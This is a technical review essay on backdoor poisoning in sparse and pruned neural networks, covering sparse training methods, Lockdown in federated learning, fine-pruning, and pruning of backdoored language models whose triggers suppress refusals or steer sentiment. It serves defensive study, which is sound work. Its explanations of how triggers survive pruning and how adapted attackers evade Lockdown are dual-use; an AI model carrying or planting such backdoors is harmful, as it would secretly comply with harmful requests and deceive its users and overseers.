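Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity*, introduced an early form of dynamic sparse training called SET (sparse evolutionary training). RigL, a later method, differs from it in one step, as Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Dynamic Sparse Training Versus Dense Training*:

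1. Choose a random mask with the desired sparsity.
2. Train the remaining weights for a set number of steps.
3. Remove some of the connections whose weights have the smallest absolute values.
4. Add the same number of connections elsewhere. SET picks their positions at random, and RigL picks the positions where the loss has the largest gradient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

A missing connection has a weight of zero, but RigL can still calculate how much the loss would change if that weight moved away from zero. To do this, it computes the gradients of all the weights, including the missing ones, each time it updates the mask.

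### How a trigger could affect the mask

The two-weight classifier shows why it matters when a method looks at the gradients. Suppose 99% of the training examples are clean and 1% are the poisoned input (−1, c) with the label +. This time, training lowers the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−ys)), where s is the score and y is 1 for the label + and −1 for the label −. If the trigger's weight w₂ is zero, the average gradients are

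∂L/∂w₁ = −0.99 / (1 + e^(w₁)) + 0.01 / (1 + e^(−w₁)),

∂L/∂w₂ = −0.01c / (1 + e^(−w₁)).

Before training, with w₁ close to zero, these are −0.49 and −0.005c. If the two weights start at the same small size, SNIP gives the task's weight a score 98 times higher than the trigger's when c = 1. Poisoned examples influence the scores only in proportion to their number, so SNIP would remove the trigger's weight first. SNIP can also score the weights on a single batch, and at a poisoning rate of 1%, a batch of 128 images has a 28% chance of containing no poisoned images.

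Now suppose training continues with only the first weight until it settles at w₁ = ln 99, or about 4.6, where its gradient is zero. The classifier gets the clean examples right with high confidence and the poisoned ones badly wrong. The gradient for w₂ has doubled, to −0.0099c. If RigL updates its mask at this point, it adds the trigger's connection.

SET adds connections at random, without using the gradient, but it can still add this one by chance. At 90% sparsity, if SET replaces 30% of its connections at each update, a given missing connection has about a 3% chance of being added each time and a 96% chance of being added at least once in 100 updates. Training on the poisoned examples then makes the new weight larger, so SET is less likely to remove it when it next drops the smallest weights. Poisoned data can therefore influence SET's mask by affecting which connections it keeps.

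Both predictions are less certain in real networks. Some clean images remain hard to classify, so other missing connections would also have large gradients, and RigL might add those instead of the trigger's connections. The network might also build a trigger detector from its existing weights before the first mask update. The poisoned images would then have a low loss and produce small gradients, so RigL would be unlikely to add connections for them. A network with a fixed random mask could also build a detector from its existing weights, so fixing the mask does not guarantee that the backdoor stays out.

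### The missing centralised test

No one seems to have published the obvious experiment, which is to train sparse networks from scratch on ordinary poisoned data and report attack success at each sparsity in one place. Chen and colleagues tried SNIP and random pruning, but only to look for extremely sparse trojan tickets.

*Silent Until Sparse* (2025) describes the closest centralised case. The attacker trains the backdoor into a network under a fixed 2:4 mask, which leaves at most two non-zero weights in every group of four. This phase resembles ordinary training on poisoned data, since the network learns to assign clean inputs their correct labels and triggered inputs the target class. But the attacker controls the whole training run, and the mask gives only 50% sparsity, so a similar backdoor might not appear in a network that someone else trains at 95% sparsity.

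The missing experiment would take less compute than the lottery ticket experiments, because each sparse network needs only one training run. Testing five methods (random masks, SNIP, GraSP, SET and RigL) at five sparsities with five random seeds would take 125 runs, plus five for dense networks. Researchers could also test whether poisoned gradients affect the mask by computing RigL's regrowth gradients on clean images alone while still training the weights on poisoned data. If attack success fell, the trigger had been influencing where RigL added connections.

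### Poison-coupling and Lockdown

Huang and colleagues, working on federated learning, began with a defence that prunes a trained model. It estimates how strongly each channel can amplify a small change in its input and removes the channels with unusually high values. On a CIFAR-10 network trained centrally on poisoned data, those channels stood out. On a federated network, all the channels had similar values and similar weight norms. Pruning enough to bring attack success down to about 30% lowered clean accuracy by roughly 35 points.

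Huang and colleagues call this poison-coupling: the weights serving the backdoor are statistically similar to those serving the task. They think it happens because malicious clients can train every weight in the network. They compare one network of each kind and don't give the poisoning rates, which could also matter. Li, Jiang and Yi found that, at low poisoning rates, backdoor neurons are hard to distinguish from clean ones even without federated learning.

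Lockdown tries to prevent poison-coupling by giving each client only part of the network to train:

1. The server gives every client the same random mask, which keeps 25% of the weights, and sends the client only those weights.
2. The client trains them on its own data for two epochs.
3. The client removes the smallest weights in each layer from its mask, and sends its mask and its updated weights to the server.
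4. The server averages the updates.
5. At the start of the next round, the client adds back as many connections as it removed, choosing those with the largest gradients on its own data.
6. After 200 rounds, the server counts how many clients' masks contain each weight and sets to zero any weight that fewer than half of them contain.

Steps 2 to 5 amount to running RigL on each client's device. Gradients from triggered images should favour connections that detect the trigger, which would make RigL risky in centralised training. Step 6, which Huang and colleagues call consensus fusion, relies on the same property. Only the malicious clients have triggered images, so only their gradients should favour those connections. If honest clients don't add them, the server can recognise these connections by how few masks contain them.

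In the main experiment, 4 of the 40 clients were malicious and stamped a trigger on half of their images. When the data was divided evenly, this made 2,500 poisoned images, or 5% of the training set. In the other setting, clients had different mixtures of classes, as they usually would in practice. The network was ResNet-9, with 6.57 million weights, except on Fashion-MNIST, where it was the smaller LeNet.

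| Data | Clean accuracy, no defence | Attack success, no defence | Clean accuracy, Lockdown | Attack success, Lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even | 91.0% | 66.1% | 90.1% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 88.8% | 86.4% | 86.1% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100, even | 70.0% | 75.7% | 66.9% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100, uneven | 67.7% | 74.8% | 63.8% | 2.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, even | 90.0% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 4.4% |
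| Fashion-MNIST, uneven | 89.2% | 87.9% | 87.1% | 15.6% |

These results are easier to interpret than those for the winning trojan ticket, because clean accuracy stayed high. Huang and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with no poisoned data. These networks assigned under 2% of triggered images to the target class, so the trigger doesn't mislead a clean model. Lockdown also cuts the traffic between server and clients to a quarter.

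When the malicious clients poisoned 5% of their images instead of half, attack success without a defence was 12.4% on evenly divided CIFAR-10 data and 17.3% on uneven data. Lockdown reduced it to 3.6% and 7.6%. On uneven data, Lockdown worked slightly better against heavy poisoning than light. Huang and colleagues say this is because a client with more poisoned images ends up with a more unusual mask.

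### Was it the sparse training or the deletion?

Lockdown trains a sparse network and then deletes some weights at the end, but only the sparse training bears on whether a sparse network resists backdoors. The most useful evidence is a run in which all 40 clients shared one mask throughout, a random 25% of the weights, so the final step could delete only weights that nobody had trained. Apart from the averaging between clients, this is ordinary sparse training with a fixed mask.

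| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, even data | Attack success, even data | Clean accuracy, uneven data | Attack success, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, no defence | 91.0% | 66.1% | 88.8% | 86.4% |
| Lockdown at zero sparsity | 91.0% | 68.4% | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| Fixed mask, 75% sparsity | 90.5% | 49.4% | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| Changing masks, 75% sparsity, with deletion | 90.1% | 7.1% | 86.1% | 3.4% |

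The network with the fixed mask clearly learned the backdoor. Its clean accuracy was 90.5%, so without the trigger it could have misclassified at most 10.6% of images from other classes as the target class. The trigger therefore accounts for at least 38.8 percentage points of the 49.4% attack success rate.

The fixed mask may have weakened the backdoor on the evenly divided data, where attack success was 17 points lower than in the dense network. But Huang and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, so we can't separate a modest effect of sparsity from variation between runs. They describe Lockdown at zero sparsity as equivalent to training with no defence, yet the two differ by 16 points on uneven data (first two rows). The fall to 7.1% and 3.4% is too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

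Small changes to the masks were enough to produce that fall. By default, a client replaces 0.01% of each layer's weights in the first round and gradually fewer after that. Over 200 rounds, this adds up to about 1% of all the weights, or 4% of those the client keeps. When Huang and colleagues made the changes ten times smaller, attack success was still only 5.2% on even data and 8.5% on uneven data. At that setting, each client replaced about 6,600 connections in total, out of the 1.64 million it kept.

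This suggests that the backdoor came to depend on a few connections that the malicious clients had added. When they could not add connections, as with the fixed mask, training put the backdoor into weights that all clients shared. Huang and colleagues' pictures of the weights fit this account. In one network, the filter in the last convolutional layer that contributed most to the target class, "horse", appeared in an attacker's mask but not in the honest client's mask used for comparison.

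They also compared two ways of adding connections. With random regrowth, as in SET, attack success was 13.0% on even data and 17.2% on uneven data. With gradient-based regrowth, as in RigL, it was 1.4% and 2.2%. Gradient-based regrowth made the attackers' masks more distinctive, so the server could delete more of the backdoor. The experiment doesn't show whether RigL or SET is safer in centralised training, where there is only one mask and no masks from an honest majority to compare it with. If poisoned gradients add a connection there, no later step deletes it for being unusual.

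Huang and colleagues also tested Lockdown with and without the final deletion, and found that deletion lowered attack success by up to 80 points and raised clean accuracy by up to 60 points. The large gain in clean accuracy suggests a problem with the comparison. The server's copy of the network starts dense, and weights outside every client's mask keep their random starting values. Without the deletion, most of the network's weights are therefore untrained and interfere with the trained ones. A fairer test would delete only the untrained weights and keep every weight that at least one client still had in its mask.

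On evenly divided data, attack success against Lockdown fell from 61.1% at 20% sparsity to 10.9% at 50%, 7.1% at 75% and 3.0% at 90%. This drop can't be attributed to sparsity alone, because sparsity also determines how much the clients' masks can differ. At 20% sparsity, every client keeps 80% of the weights, so an attacker can train most of the network along with everyone else, and the server has few unusual connections to delete. Separating the two effects would require repeating the fixed-mask run at each level, but Huang and colleagues report it only at 75%.

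### Adapted attacks and later tests

Lockdown assumes that malicious clients follow its rules for updating masks. Huang and colleagues tested attackers who broke these rules so that their backdoor stayed in weights that honest clients also kept. Attack success returned to roughly its undefended level on uneven data and rose to about half or more on even data. Larger mask changes restored protection against one of these attacks. The researchers found no remedy for attackers who already know which weights the server will keep, but the server doesn't normally share that information.

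These attacks are also relevant to sparse networks in general, because the attackers trained their backdoor within the shared quarter of the weights and it worked, as it did with the fixed mask.

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, compared Lockdown with their own defence. They used 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, and averaged the results over three attacks with two poisoning rates each. On CIFAR-10, Lockdown reduced average attack success from 61.68% without a defence to 6.91%, which agrees well with the original results. On CIFAR-100, with a different network, it reduced the average from 97.52% to 27.38%. Attack success with Lockdown on CIFAR-100 ranged from under 1% for one attack to 55.21% for the BadNets trigger at the lower poisoning rate.

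Lockdown failed when Xu and colleagues simulated 100 clients and let only 20 of them take part in each round. Attack success was 99.99% on even data and 99.92% on uneven data, and clean accuracy was 83.52% and 73.91%. They don't isolate the cause. The masks may have had less time to diverge, because each client updated its mask in only a fifth of the rounds. But Lockdown had worked for Huang and colleagues with mask changes ten times smaller than usual, so slower divergence is probably not the whole explanation. The failure matters in practice because large systems with many phones or other small devices usually involve only some of them at a time. No one seems to have published another test of Lockdown in 2026.

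*SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021), another federated defence with a similar name, makes the updates sparse but keeps the network dense. In each round, the server limits the size of each client's update, adds the updates together, and applies only the largest changes. Because the network is dense, the results don't show how a sparse network responds to poisoned data.

### Robustness to corrupted images

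Without a direct centralised test, how sparse training handles other unusual inputs is only indirect evidence of how it handles triggers. Wu and colleagues trained dense and dynamically sparse networks on clean data, then tested them on images and videos with added noise, blur and other damage. In nine combinations of data and network, at sparsities of 10% or 40%, the best sparse method beat dense training by 0.3 to 2.7 points. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet34 trained with SET at 50% sparsity beat its dense counterpart on 18 of 19 kinds of damage.

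They attribute the gains to how sparse networks use fine detail (high-frequency information). When they filtered this detail out of the test images, the sparse networks lost less accuracy than the dense ones, which suggests that sparse networks rely on it less. A small trigger patch with sharp edges contains a lot of fine detail, so a sparse network might also respond less to it.

However, training rewards a network for detecting a trigger that perfectly predicts the target label, whereas noise in a test image carries no information about the class, so the network does better to ignore it. A preference for coarse features on clean data might slow the learning of a trigger, though perhaps not one with little fine detail, such as a faintly blended picture. Wu and colleagues did not train on triggers or measure attack success. Greater robustness could even help the attacker if it keeps the backdoor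 working when a triggered photograph is noisy or blurred.

Most of the gains also appeared at moderate sparsity. Wu and colleagues limit their hypothesis to low sparsity and leave high sparsity for future work, whereas the fixed-mask run in Lockdown used 75% sparsity.

### Learning from hard examples

Poisoned images start out as hard examples, because their labels contradict what they show. In *Are Sparse Neural Networks Better Hard Sample Learners?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked whether sparse networks can learn from hard examples. To find hard images in CIFAR-100 and in TinyImageNet, a larger collection of small photographs, they trained a network on all the images and scored each one by the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. They then trained new networks on only the hardest 50% or 30% of the images.

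Sparse networks often matched or beat dense ones. SET and SNIP did especially well at high sparsity when training data were scarce, probably because the dense networks overfitted. Lottery tickets rewound to step 0 did worse as sparsity increased. Xiao and colleagues found similar patterns when they trained on noisy or blurred images, although with all the data the sparse networks had an advantage mainly at lower sparsity. They suggest that very sparse networks may be less able to learn from many hard examples.

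If poisoned images behaved like these hard images, a sparse network might learn the backdoor about as well as a dense one at moderate sparsity and less well at high sparsity. But Xiao and colleagues measured accuracy on test images, not how well the networks fitted the hard training images. A network can do well on test images by learning only what hard images have in common with easy ones, but to learn a backdoor it has to fit the poisoned images' contradictory labels.

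Poisoned images may also stop being hard very quickly. Suppose an attacker stamps the trigger on a picture of a truck and labels it "bird", and the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.9 and "bird" 0.02. The distance between the prediction and the label is at least √(0.9² + 0.98²), or 1.33, close to the maximum of 1.41. Once the network has learned the trigger, it predicts "bird" with near certainty and the distance falls almost to zero. Ordinary hard photographs, with cluttered backgrounds or odd colours, share no pattern that could make them easy so suddenly.

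## Does a trained model keep its backdoor when pruned for deployment?

A trained model usually keeps its backdoor after pruning, provided that it still performs well on its real task. The remaining weights keep their trained values, so the backdoor survives unless it depended on the removed weights. In one set of tests, removing half the weights from backdoored image classifiers barely reduced the attack's success rate. Results for language models are more mixed, and they are harder to interpret because heavy pruning garbles the text that researchers use to score the attack.

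### Neurons that clean inputs leave idle

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) proposed removing backdoors by pruning. They reasoned that a network must have spare capacity if it can learn a backdoor without losing accuracy on clean inputs, and that the backdoor might use neurons that clean inputs leave inactive. In a backdoored face recognition network, they found neurons that responded to faces with the trigger but hardly at all to clean ones.

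Their defence needs some clean data but no knowledge of the trigger:

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record each neuron's average activation.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure clean accuracy, and repeat step 2 until it falls below a chosen limit.

Pruning first removes neurons that no input activates, with no effect. It then removes neurons that only the trigger activates, which lowers attack success without reducing clean accuracy. Eventually it removes neurons used for the real task, and the defender stops when clean accuracy drops.

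Liu and colleagues pruned three backdoored networks and stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. Attack success fell from 99% to 0% for face recognition, where the trigger was a pair of sunglasses. It fell from 77% to 13% for spoken digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

These attacks used a lot of poisoned data. Liu and colleagues put the sunglasses on 180 of 1,283 people, added 300 poisoned recordings to 3,000 clean ones, and added a poisoned copy of every traffic sign image. With fewer poisoned examples, the backdoor's neurons might be harder to separate from the rest, as Li, Jiang and Yi found for a different pruning method. Attack success dropped sharply only after the defence had removed 68% to 82% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when they have removed enough.

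Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker who expects this defence can make the backdoor share neurons with the real task. They therefore recommended fine-pruning, which prunes the network and then fine-tunes it on clean data. This cut the attack success rate to 0% in some cases, while accuracy on clean inputs fell by only 0.4%.

### Backdoors without idle neurons

Some later experiments found few idle neurons to remove, even when the attacker made no effort to avoid them. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) used the idea to build a detector that flags a network if more than 0.1% of its neurons are nearly inactive on clean images. The detector missed both of their backdoored ResNet-18 networks, although the trigger, a white square, worked more than 99% of the time. This result depends on how inactive a neuron must be to count as idle, but Zhu and colleagues' experiment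 also supports it. They removed inactive neurons until clean accuracy had fallen by nine points, and the BadNets patch still worked 97% of the time.

The spiking networks in *Temporal Poisoning* are another example. They classify recordings from cameras that report changes in brightness as separate events. The trigger changes only the timing of these events, for instance by squeezing a recording into one short burst.

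When pruning could lower clean accuracy by at most four percentage points, about the same limit Liu and colleagues used, removing the least active neurons left attack success unchanged in three of the six combinations of dataset and network. The burst trigger had worked 100% of the time in those three combinations but only 63% to 84% of the time in the others, where its success rate also varied more between training runs. If the pruning test used that trigger, attack success fell only where the backdoor was already unreliable before pruning.

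The paper's explanation is that an attack which changes only the data has to use neurons already active on clean samples. This must be incomplete, because Liu and colleagues' networks also learned their backdoors from altered data and did have inactive neurons. The order of training may matter too. The spiking networks trained on clean data first, with poisoned samples added only in the final 10 to 12 epochs, when few inactive neurons may have been left. The experiment also omitted the fine-tuning stage, so it doesn't show whether full fine-pruning would have worked.

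### Why ranking weights by size can miss an idle neuron

Magnitude pruning takes no account of activity, and a neuron can be idle on clean inputs and still have large weights.

Suppose one neuron takes the brightness x of a corner pixel and outputs max(0, 3x − 2), and x never exceeds 0.5 in clean images. The neuron then outputs 0 on every clean image and 1 when a trigger sets x to 1. A second neuron multiplies a feature present in every clean image by 0.1. Liu and colleagues' method removes the first neuron because it is idle on clean images. Magnitude pruning removes the second neuron's weight of 0.1 and keeps the first neuron's weight of 3, so the backdoor survives. Backdoor neurons often do have unusually large weights, at least when the poisoning rate is high.

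Language models have other common pruning methods. According to Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, vLLM, a popular program for running these models, supports three: magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT. Wanda gives each weight w the score

|w| · ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ measures the strength of the signal that the weight receives when the model reads a sample of ordinary text. Wanda then removes the lowest-scoring weights for each neuron. SparseGPT uses a related score and also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones.

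Wanda's score takes activity into account, much as Liu and colleagues' method does. A weight of 3 that receives a signal of 0.01 scores 0.03, while a weight of 0.1 that receives a signal of 1 scores 0.1. If both feed the same neuron, Wanda removes the larger weight first. It could therefore cut a connection that carries a signal only when the trigger is present.

In practice, however, Wanda and SparseGPT remove mostly the same weights as magnitude pruning. *All-in-One* (2026) reports an overlap of more than 90% in two language models, so the choice of weights depends mostly on their size. The few weights on which the methods disagree could still matter to a backdoor.

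### Image classifiers with half their weights removed

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, report attack success before and after magnitude pruning for several backdoored networks. They trained image classifiers on clean data, then fine-tuned them with 20% of the images poisoned by a white square in the corner. They also used a trigger word in the question to plant a backdoor in Phi-2, a small language model that answers questions about a passage. The table shows selected results with 50% of the weights removed from the image classifiers and 40% from Phi-2.

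| Network and data | Clean accuracy before pruning | Clean accuracy after pruning | Attack success before pruning | Attack success after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 81.9% | 80.0% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 84.1% | 96.7% | 96.6% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny-ImageNet | 41.4% | 41.2% | 98.1% | 96.7% |
| ResNet18, Tiny-ImageNet | 56.7% | 55.4% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
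| Phi-2, question answering | 91.0% | 86.5% | 100% | 100% |

The largest drop in attack success for any image classifier was 1.4 points. Clean accuracy stayed high, so these results can't come from a network that always gives the same answer. For the pruned ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the trigger must account for at least 81 points of the 98.3% attack success.

But these backdoors differ from ordinary ones because, during fine-tuning, Evans and Tanner also trained pruned copies of each network to respond to the trigger. For the image classifiers, they used the same sparsities that they later tested. This may have moved the backdoor into weights that pruning would keep. An attacker who can only poison the data can't train the network this way, so an ordinary backdoor might survive pruning less well. Phi-2 is a partial exception, because its backdoor survived at 40% sparsity but may not have been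 trained for more than 10%. Evans and Tanner list only 5% and 10% as training sparsities for question answering.

A more typical test would train the networks without the pruned copies, then prune the finished networks to 50%, 70% and 90%. This would take little extra work because Evans and Tanner have published their code.

Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits instead of removing weights, also tends to leave ordinary backdoors working. Pandey and Ye found that attack success on CIFAR-10 stayed at 99.8% with 8-bit weights. With 4-bit weights it was still 91.0%, even though clean accuracy fell from 90.8% to 52.7%.

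Some models are built to show a backdoor only after compression, so a dense model's clean test does not clear its pruned copy.

### Backdoored language models in ToxScreen

Hughes and colleagues ran a broader test on the backdoored language models in *ToxScreen*, which have 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, usually with a poisoning rate of 10%. They report pruning results for two kinds of attack. In refusal suppression, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In sentiment steering, it makes the model answer harmless requests in a strongly negative tone. One of the triggers is the word "pls".

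Hughes and colleagues expected pruning to damage the backdoor more than the model's general abilities. A model learns those abilities from a huge, varied body of text, so many parts of the network should contribute to each one. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of poisoned examples might instead create a small circuit that pruning could break.

They compared five ways of pruning:

- removing whole attention heads
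- removing MLP layers, which process each word's representation separately
- removing the smallest weights across the whole model
- removing the smallest weights within each layer
- removing weights at random

They applied each method to every backdoored model at sparsities of 0%, 10%, 50% and 90%. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

For refusal suppression, the results at 50% sparsity seemed to support the hypothesis. Removing attention heads cut attack success from about 21% to 10%, and removing MLP layers cut it to 7%. The MMLU score fell to between 0.43 and 0.45, about three quarters of its original value. Removing individual weights across the whole model cut attack success to about 2%, but also cut MMLU to 0.30.

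The sentiment-steering backdoor survived pruning better. Removing heads or layers at 50% sparsity reduced attack success from 46% to about 26%, while MMLU fell from 0.58 to about 0.44. At 90% sparsity, attack success rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU fell to 0.24. Hughes and colleagues concluded that the sentiment backdoor is spread at least as widely through the network as general ability, and that pruning sometimes strengthens it.

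### Correcting the MMLU scores for guessing

MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 0.25. Pruning lowers the model's score from 0.58 to 0.44, or from 0.33 above chance to 0.19 above it. The pruned model therefore keeps 58% of the unpruned model's advantage over guessing, although its raw score is 76% as high.

The table applies this correction to all the results at 50% sparsity, assuming an unpruned score of 0.58 throughout. Hughes and colleagues give one MMLU range for removing heads and removing layers, so the first two rows share it.

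| Attack and pruning method | Attack success kept | Raw MMLU score kept | MMLU above chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression, attention heads | 48% | 74–78% | 55–61% |
| Refusal suppression, MLP layers | 33% | 74–78% | 55–61% |
| Refusal suppression, individual weights | 10% | 52% | 15% |
| Sentiment steering, heads or layers | 57% | 76% | 58% |

In the raw scores, both backdoors seem to weaken faster than general ability. After the correction, the sentiment backdoor and general ability weaken by about the same amount, which agrees with Hughes and colleagues' reading. The refusal backdoor still weakens faster, but the gap is small when attention heads are removed. Removing individual weights left little of either the backdoor or the model's knowledge.

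Attack success needs a similar correction, because some models comply with harmful requests even without the trigger. With each model's strongest refusal backdoors, this untriggered rate ranged from 0% to 45% before pruning. Hughes and colleagues don't report the rate after pruning. If the untriggered rate averaged 10% across all the models, the trigger would account for only 11 of the original 21 percentage points, and a pruned model with 10% attack success might not be responding to the trigger at all.

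Damage to the model could also lower the refusal score without affecting the backdoor. A response counts as a success only if it carries out the harmful request, while an MMLU question needs only a choice among four options. A damaged model might become unable to write a long, coherent answer while it can still pick the right option, even if the trigger still stopped it from refusing. One way to check would be to give the pruned models harmless requests that need answers of similar length and count how many they complete.

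### Does heavy pruning strengthen the sentiment backdoor?

Damage may have the opposite effect on the sentiment score. Another language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, judges whether each answer is strongly negative. Its instructions describe negative text as over-the-top or dramatically pessimistic, "rather than calm, neutral, or professional", and allow only a yes or a no, with no option for nonsense. If a pruned model produces a jumble of words, the judge might output yes because the text is not calm or professional.

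The pruned models probably did produce a lot of bad text. At 90% sparsity, their MMLU score was no better than guessing. Egashira and colleagues found that even 50% magnitude pruning reduced an unattacked Qwen model's score to 0% on several benchmarks. But a model could fail every exam question and still write fluent, gloomy sentences when the trigger appears. That would be a real backdoor that survived pruning even though the model's knowledge didn't, much as pruning kept the faint trigger and removed the task in the two-weight example.

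The unpruned results give another reason to suspect the judge. Before pruning, even the strongest sentiment-steering backdoor succeeded only 5% and 8% of the time on two of the six models. If those two rates stayed the same after pruning and the other four rose to 100%, the average would be 69%. Hughes and colleagues don't explain what the range of 61% to 81% covers. If it gives the averages for different pruning methods, and each model counts equally, averages above 69% are possible only if pruning also made models without a working backdoor sound negative.

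The rate of negative answers without the trigger would show whether pruning strengthened the backdoor. Before pruning, this rate was between 1% and 3% for the strongest sentiment backdoors. If it is still that low at 90% sparsity, the trigger is causing the negative answers and the backdoor has become stronger. If it has risen to 60% or more, most of the answers are negative whether or not the trigger is present. Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean version of every model. Pruning these clean models in the same way would show how often damage alone produces text that the judge classifies as negative. They say they are releasing the poisoned models and evaluation code, so the test without the trigger shouldn't require new training.

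The results may not carry over to the pruning methods that engineers prefer for language models. *ToxScreen* didn't test Wanda or SparseGPT, which do less damage than plain magnitude pruning. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compared language models' internal features before and after pruning and found that, at 50% sparsity, Wanda preserved 71% of them in a Llama model while magnitude pruning preserved 51%. A model pruned with Wanda would probably keep more of its general ability, and may well keep more of its backdoor too.

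### Does it help to choose the attention heads more carefully?

Hughes and colleagues were testing where backdoors are stored, so they didn't try to optimise pruning as a defence. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) did in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, which compares six ways of choosing which attention heads to remove from BERT. The model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the attacker wanted it to label negative reviews as positive. One trigger was an unusual sentence structure, and the other was a writing style, such as that of the Bible or poetry.

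The gradient method is closest to the idea behind fine-pruning. It measures how strongly the error on clean reviews depends on each head and removes the heads that affect it least. The layer-wise method removes the heads with the lowest variance, taking more from the later layers. In the reinforcement-learning method, an agent removes either a random head or one with low variance. The Bayesian method removes heads with low uncertainty, and the random method combines several randomly pruned models.

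The defender in this scenario has clean data and also uses it to fine-tune the model. Chapagain and colleagues therefore included three baselines without pruning: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with a higher learning rate, and maximum entropy fine-tuning, which tries to disrupt the backdoor early on by encouraging less confident answers. The table shows how often each model classified negative reviews as positive:

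| Method | Sentence-structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning only, higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuning only, maximum entropy | 49.2% | 29.8% |
| Gradient | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| Gradient, with a penalty that favours sparsity | 33.6% | 31.6% |
| Layer-wise | 37.4% | 33.0% |
| Random | 37.5% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.5% | 28.1% |
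| Bayesian | 37.4% | 29.5% |

All of these methods did little harm to clean accuracy, which stayed between about 91% and 93%. The best pruning method cut the error rate by 10 points for the sentence-structure trigger and by 7 points for the style trigger. But fine-tuning at a higher learning rate did almost as well without removing any heads. It trailed the best pruning methods by 1.7 and 0.1 points, which is less than its own reported variation of about 4 points.

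Which heads are pruned may matter somewhat, since the gradient method beat random pruning by 6 points for the sentence-structure trigger. For the style trigger, it beat random pruning by only 2 points, and reinforcement learning did better. No method was clearly best for both triggers.

It is also unclear how much of the backdoor was left. Chapagain and colleagues don't report how often a clean model misclassifies the same rewritten reviews. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, a clean BERT gave the attacker's label to 79% of reviews rewritten as poetry, far more than any rate in this table. The 28% left after the best defence could therefore include many reviews that were misclassified only because the rewriting made them hard to classify. If so, pruning and fine-tuning may have removed more of the backdoor than the table suggests.

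## Are networks with fewer weights harder to backdoor in the first place?

Having fewer weights probably makes a network somewhat harder to backdoor, but removing 50% to 90% of them is unlikely to prevent a backdoor that uses a simple trigger. In theory, a backdoor needs very little capacity beyond what the real task requires. In experiments, smaller language models have often been harder to backdoor than larger ones, but the attacks usually still worked. Strong regularization, which limits the size of the weights rather than their number, stopped the attack in some simple classifiers while clean accuracy stayed high.

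### Memorization capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) showed that whether a two-class classification problem can be backdoored depends on memorization capacity, which is the number of extra things a classifier could learn without changing its answers on real data.

Let H be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, and let h* be a classifier in H that labels every clean input correctly. Take k groups of inputs that don't overlap. The learner can memorize these groups on top of h* if, for every way of assigning the labels + and − to the groups, H contains a classifier that

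- gives every input in a group that group's assigned label, and
- agrees with h* on clean inputs with probability 1.

The memorization capacity is the largest k for which such groups exist.

For a backdoor, a group is all the inputs from outside the target class with one particular trigger added. Manoj and Blum prove that a successful attack exists if the capacity for such groups is at least 1, while no attack can succeed in their framework if it is zero. A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k different triggers at once.

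By this count, an attacker who stamps the same square on 500 images adds one group, not 500, so the backdoor needs a capacity of only 1. Even if making a network sparse cuts its capacity by 90%, that doesn't rule out the attack unless no spare capacity is left.

The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success in their proof doesn't depend on the number of clean examples, so the poisoning rate can be tiny. The number needed grows with the VC dimension of H, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. Flexible models may not need more poison in practice, though, because the proof has to cover every classifier that fits the training data, including ones that gradient descent is unlikely to find.

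### Spare dimensions in a linear classifier

Suppose inputs have d dimensions but clean data vary in only s of them. The attacker can choose a trigger that moves inputs in a direction in which clean data never vary. A linear classifier can then respond to the trigger without changing its score for any clean input, and its memorization capacity is at least d − s. The two-weight classifier from earlier is the smallest case, with d = 2 and s = 1. If d is large enough compared with s, the attacker may not need to know in which directions clean data don't vary, because a random direction lies mostly outside the clean data and works as a trigger.

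Pruning a linear classifier removes dimensions, but the effect depends on which ones. Suppose inputs have 1,000 coordinates and clean data use 100 of them:

| Weights removed | Task coordinates left | Spare coordinates left |
|---|---|---|
| 500, all from unused coordinates | 100 | 400 |
| 900, all from unused coordinates | 100 | 0 |
| 900, chosen at random | about 10 | about 90 |

The networks in the last two rows are equally sparse, but only one of them avoids the backdoor. The random mask removes most of the network's ability to do the task but still leaves ample capacity for a trigger.

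Manoj and Blum also describe a setting with zero capacity. Clean data fill a disc in two dimensions, and a straight line through the centre separates the two classes. The learner can only rotate this line. Any rotation changes the labels in two wedges of the disc, and both contain clean data, so the classifier can't learn anything extra without making mistakes on the real task.

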